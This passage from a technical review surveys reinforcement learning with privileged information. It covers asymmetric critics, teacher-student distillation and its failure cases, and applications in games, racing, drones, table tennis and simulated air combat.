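where V(h) is the value that correct training requires. No such equation holds in general for V(s). In their experiments on eight navigation games, only the critic with both inputs learned to solve the two versions of Heaven-Hell. The critic with the state alone failed outright on four of the eight games, including those two, and did well on only one. In Pinto's experiments a single image showed the whole workspace, so the policy missed almost nothing and the problem did not arise.

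Giving the critic the exact state during training cannot raise the best return that a sensor-limited policy could reach, but it can speed up learning. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, attribute the benefit to the policy's limited memory. Two histories that imply different beliefs may produce the same memory, which they call aliasing. A critic that relies on this memory cannot tell the histories apart, and because it learns each value partly from its own estimate of the next one, the error spreads to other estimates. Adding the exact state removes this source of error because the state and the memory together have the Markov property. Their proof covers critics that are linear in a fixed set of features, while most practical critics are neural networks.

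The critic does not always need the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that giving the critic any additional signal that depends on the state does not bias the policy's training. In their tests, well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better. In a game, such a signal can be the opponent's private information, as in DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which trained with a critic that also received what the opponent could see.

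### A teacher with the exact state

Teacher-student training first solves the game with exact information, then transfers the solution to a student. *MARCH* (2026) uses this method to train a humanoid robot to walk across widely spaced footholds. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning from the robot's normal observations plus privileged information from the simulator. The student then learns to produce the teacher's actions from the normal observations alone, and only the student runs on the robot.

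In 2019 Dian Chen and colleagues applied the method to simulated driving, with a teacher that received the exact traffic layout and a student that received camera images. According to *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), this worked significantly better than learning from raw sensor data alone. Bajcsy and colleagues went further and gave their robot pursuer's teacher the path that the evader was about to take.

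The student can be trained with behaviour cloning, in which the teacher plays and the student learns to copy its actions, or with DAgger, in which the student plays and the teacher labels each step with the action it would have taken. With DAgger, the student therefore also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

### What copying cannot teach

A student that cannot see which door hides a reward should look before choosing, but it cannot learn this by copying a teacher that sees the correct door and walks straight to it. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives two small games of this kind. In the first, a reward of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the student can listen to find out which, at a penalty of 0.1. In the second, nobody can listen, and the reward is 2 if it is behind the left door and 1 if it is behind the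 right.

| Player | Equal rewards, listening costs 0.1 | Rewards of 2 and 1, no listening |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher that knows the door | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best player that doesn't know | 0.9 | 1 |
| Student that copies the teacher | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the first game, missing information makes a loss of 0.1 unavoidable. Copying the teacher adds a loss of 0.4, which more examples would not reduce. Copying also fails in the second game, where there is nothing to look for. The teacher opens each door half the time, so the student does too, although it would earn more by always opening the left one. The student can't learn from the teacher's actions that a mistake on the left loses twice as much as a mistake on the right.

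An unpredictable opponent has the same effect. In the ship and bomber game with a lag of two steps, a ship that keeps its direction 80 per cent of the time ends up two cells ahead with probability 0.64, in the same cell with probability 0.20 and two cells behind with probability 0.16. A teacher that knew the ship's next two moves would always hit. A student that copied the teacher's choices in the same proportions would hit 48 per cent of the time, whereas always aiming two cells ahead would hit 64 per cent. The student could fix this by always taking its most likely action, but that wouldn't help in the example with unequal rewards, where both doors are equally likely.

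*PAST* (2026) proves that an extreme version of this problem can occur in models that generate sequences. A player writes a sequence of binary digits and wins if they are all the same. The student starts by choosing each digit at random, so with ten digits it wins 0.2 per cent of the time. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished sequence and recommends that digit at every position. A player that followed this advice throughout would always win. But the last digit of the student's sequence is unrelated to the earlier ones, so the advice looks random to the student, which learns nothing from it.

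The student could have won every time by repeating its first digit, so none of the loss is due to missing information. Behaviour cloning, which trains the student on runs the teacher played, would have taught it to do this, because every digit in those runs equals the first. DAgger, which corrects the student's own runs, fails here, although it is usually the safer way to collect examples.

### When copying is sound

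Copying causes no lasting loss if the student can work out everything that the teacher sees. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) call one such case the deterministic filter condition. Under this condition, the player's belief always settles on a single state, even if no single observation reveals it. They prove that the experience and computation needed for teacher-student training then grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The irreducible loss is also zero, since a player with a perfect record of the past could do as well as the teacher.

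Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, extend the analysis to sensors that are occasionally wrong. In their model, each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be anything at all with probability δ. If the game itself is deterministic, each further observation narrows down the state and nothing blurs it again. For a game of H steps with S states, a student that uses the last L observations and actions falls short of the teacher by at most

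a constant × δ + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

on a scale where the highest possible return is 1. With δ = 0.001, 1,000 steps and 100 states, the second term is 1.3 for L = 4, which guarantees nothing. For L = 6 it is 0.01. The first term comes from the opening steps, when the student has too few observations, and it does not grow with the length of the game.

Random transitions remove this guarantee. If the state is redrawn at every step, earlier observations are useless, and a student that misreads 1 per cent of states matches the teacher's choices for 100 steps in a row only 37 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of memory prevents such departures from the teacher's choices. Their result limits how closely a student can copy the teacher's behaviour, but it does not measure how much reward the student loses. When every state is redrawn, a wrong action loses only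 that step's reward.

The experiments by Song and colleagues agree qualitatively with the theory. On three simulated walking tasks without motor noise, DAgger reached the highest returns and learned faster than reinforcement learning without a teacher. Behaviour cloning kept up on the easiest task but fell behind on the humanoid and the dog. When random errors were added to the motor commands, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels. Giving the student more past frames did not help, but doing the same for the policy that learned from rewards sometimes did.

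An opponent that chooses at random has much the same effect on a student as motor noise. Copying a teacher that sees the exact state should therefore work better the more accurately the student can infer the opponent's moves from what it has seen. Neither set of experiments tested this.

### Teachers that the student can follow

One remedy is to have the student also learn from rewards and rely less on the teacher where copying fails. Li and colleagues found that one such method, ADVISOR, became little more than ordinary PPO on a task with missing information, because it treated the teacher as impossible to copy.

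Their own method, guided policy optimization (GPO), prevents the teacher from getting too far ahead. It repeats four steps:

1. The teacher, which has the exact state, plays and collects experience.
2. A small reinforcement-learning update improves the teacher.
3. The student copies the improved teacher.
4. The program resets the teacher to the student's behaviour.

In the game with listening, the teacher opens each door about half the time after a reset and earns about 0.5. If the reward is on the left, opening the left door earns 0.5 more than this average, opening the right door earns 0.5 less, and listening earns 0.4 more. The update therefore makes "left" and "listen" more likely, or "right" and "listen" if the reward is on the right. The student cannot distinguish the two cases, so when it copies the teacher, the changes for the doors cancel and only the increase in listening remains.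 Over many rounds the student learns to listen first, though the teacher never needed to.

Li and colleagues prove that if the teacher is reset to match the student exactly, each round is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning update of the student. In practice, they only keep the teacher close to the student. They tested GPO on simulated robots, where the student received no speeds and only noisy versions of the other readings. GPO generally did best, followed by PPO with a privileged critic. Methods that copied a finished teacher did well only on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and got rapidly worse as the noise increased. On 15 card and board games that test memory, the privileged critic had a smaller advantage over plain PPO. GPO did worse than plain PPO on one of the hardest games, probably because the student's memory could not hold the information that the teacher's actions depended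 on.

Song and colleagues keep the usual order of training but train the teacher with more motor noise than the student will face. A runner with exact information can pass very close to a wall if its legs are steady, but learns to keep its distance if they are not. The unsteady runner's actions change less between neighbouring positions, so a student that is unsure of its position can copy them more safely. When the student's task had motor noise of 0.2, the best teachers had trained with more than 0.2. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and there was no gain when the task had no motor noise.

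### The same game with exact and with limited information

In mahjong, a player who can see every tile has a large advantage over a normal player, from whom most tiles are hidden. Suphx, a program Microsoft researchers presented in 2020, began training with all tiles visible. Its developers found that a normal player could not learn well by copying such an "oracle", because the oracle played far better than a player with limited information could. They therefore removed the hidden tiles from the oracle's input at random, more and more often, until it had become a normal player, and then continued training. Suphx reached a stable rank of 8.74 dan on the Tenhou platform, above 99.99 per cent of ranked human players. Those players cannot see the hidden tiles either, so the rank doesn't measure how much Suphx still loses to an oracle.

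PerfectDou (2022) plays DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third. During training, its critic receives all the hands, while its policy receives only what a player would know. It beat DouZero, the strongest earlier program, but the two also differ in their learning algorithms, so the margin does not measure the benefit of giving the critic all the hands.

Agents have learned to race in the game Gran Turismo with exact information and with camera images. Sony's GT Sophy received exact measurements of the track and the other cars, and its team beat four of the world's best drivers by 104 points to 52 in 2021. In 2024, Miguel Vasco and colleagues trained an agent that drives using the camera image and readings from its own car, with a critic that also received information about the course ahead. It beat the best human lap times with no other cars on the track.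 A 2025 successor added a memory for the track layout and for opponents no longer in view, and raced at champion level against other cars. The loss of exact information evidently did not prevent superhuman driving, but a track is a favourable case because it never changes and the agent can memorise it.

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varies the information more directly. Its pursuer receives the evader's exact position and velocity. When the researchers hid the velocity in otherwise identical simulations, the pursuer was slower and made fewer captures. A policy with memory could probably avoid part of this loss by estimating the velocity from successive positions, but this pursuer has no memory.

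Gonultas and Isler (2024), in *Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints*, restricted a simulated pursuer car's view of the evader to a 90-degree sector with a range of 7.5 metres. As with Suphx, training began with better information, here an all-round view to 10 metres, which they reduced over the first quarter of the episodes. Otherwise, the pursuer might not have met the evader often enough to learn. The trained pursuer caught a trained evader in 58 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent for a hand-written rule that steers towards the evader. It caught a simpler evader faster when Gonultas and Isler widened or lengthened its view without retraining it, so the limited sensor did slow it down.

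### Pursuit with real robots

Physical robots face both noise and delay, although laboratories often keep both small. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew two quadrotors, each weighing about 40 grams, against each other. Training included a 20-millisecond delay between command and action and random changes to mass, thrust and drag, but the published settings contain no sensor noise. In flight, a motion-capture system measured both drones 100 times a second. At the evaders' highest recorded speed of 3.7 metres per second, a drone travels about 7.4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, almost half the distance that counted as a capture.

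The researchers did not adjust the policies on the hardware. The table shows the results for their main pursuer, which had trained against a mixture of earlier opponents weighted toward the difficult ones.

| Evader | Flights | Captures |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers | 5 | 5 |
| Flies in a circle | 5 | 5 |
| Moves away from the pursuer and the walls | 5 | 4 |
| Steered by a person | 3 | 3 |
| Trained by the same method | 5 | 5 |
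| Trained against all earlier opponents equally | 5 | 2 |
| Trained against only the latest opponent | 3 | 3 |

The pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights, so the policy clearly works outside the simulator. How much performance it lost in the move to hardware is harder to determine. It caught the evader that moves away from the pursuer and the walls in 71 per cent of simulated episodes and in four out of five real flights, but the conditions differed. The simulated episodes started all over the arena and had a time limit of 10 seconds instead of 12. A capture in simulation also required the drones to come within 10 centimetres of each other. The flights used 15 centimetres because the real drones' guards would have touched before the drones got within 10. The larger distance alone makes the capture zone 3.4 times as big. A fair measurement would need the same starting positions, time limit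 and capture distance in simulation and on hardware.

Gonultas and Isler moved their pursuer from simulation to a robot car, which chased a smaller car driven by a person at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. In training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent to the normalized states and actions, but they mention no delay. The physical arena was too small for the limited field of view to matter, so they used motion capture to give the pursuer full information, with speeds calculated from positions 10 times a second. The real pursuer therefore had better information than the simulated one. They present sample chases but no success rate. The chases show that the policy can run on a real car, but not how well it copes with poor sensors.

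### Contests against people

Drone racing is a harder test because the drone has to find its own position. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced their drone Swift, which relies on an onboard camera and motion sensors, against three human champions. Before the races, they flew it under motion capture and compared its estimated position with the true one. They fitted one statistical model to the errors in the estimates and another to the forces the simulator missed, and trained the policy further with both. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Lambrechts and colleagues count Swift among the successes of training with privileged information.

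When a policy beats a person, both players have imperfect information, so the win doesn't show how much the policy loses by lacking exact information. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds and its human opponents in about 220, and it had onboard motion sensors while the pilots had only video. If a drone with exact information could finish a lap in 15 seconds, Swift in 17 and a pilot in 18 (invented figures), Swift would win every race but still be two seconds a lap slower than the drone with exact information. Swift also ignored its opponent, so its results don't show how a policy copes with a rival who exploits its errors.

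Ignoring the opponent is harder in table tennis, because every shot is a reply. David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a robot arm in a simulator that included noisy ball readings and delays in the cameras and motors. In 2024 it won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. Players found that it handled backspin badly and exploited this. The robot may have struggled because spin is hard to measure from a ball's position or because it had too little practice against backspin, and the match results are not enough to tell which.

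The best-known machine victory in air combat came in 2020, when a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The program received exact information about both aircraft, while the pilot had to follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. In 2023, learned policies flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, where sensor errors and delays were real. DARPA has not disclosed who won.
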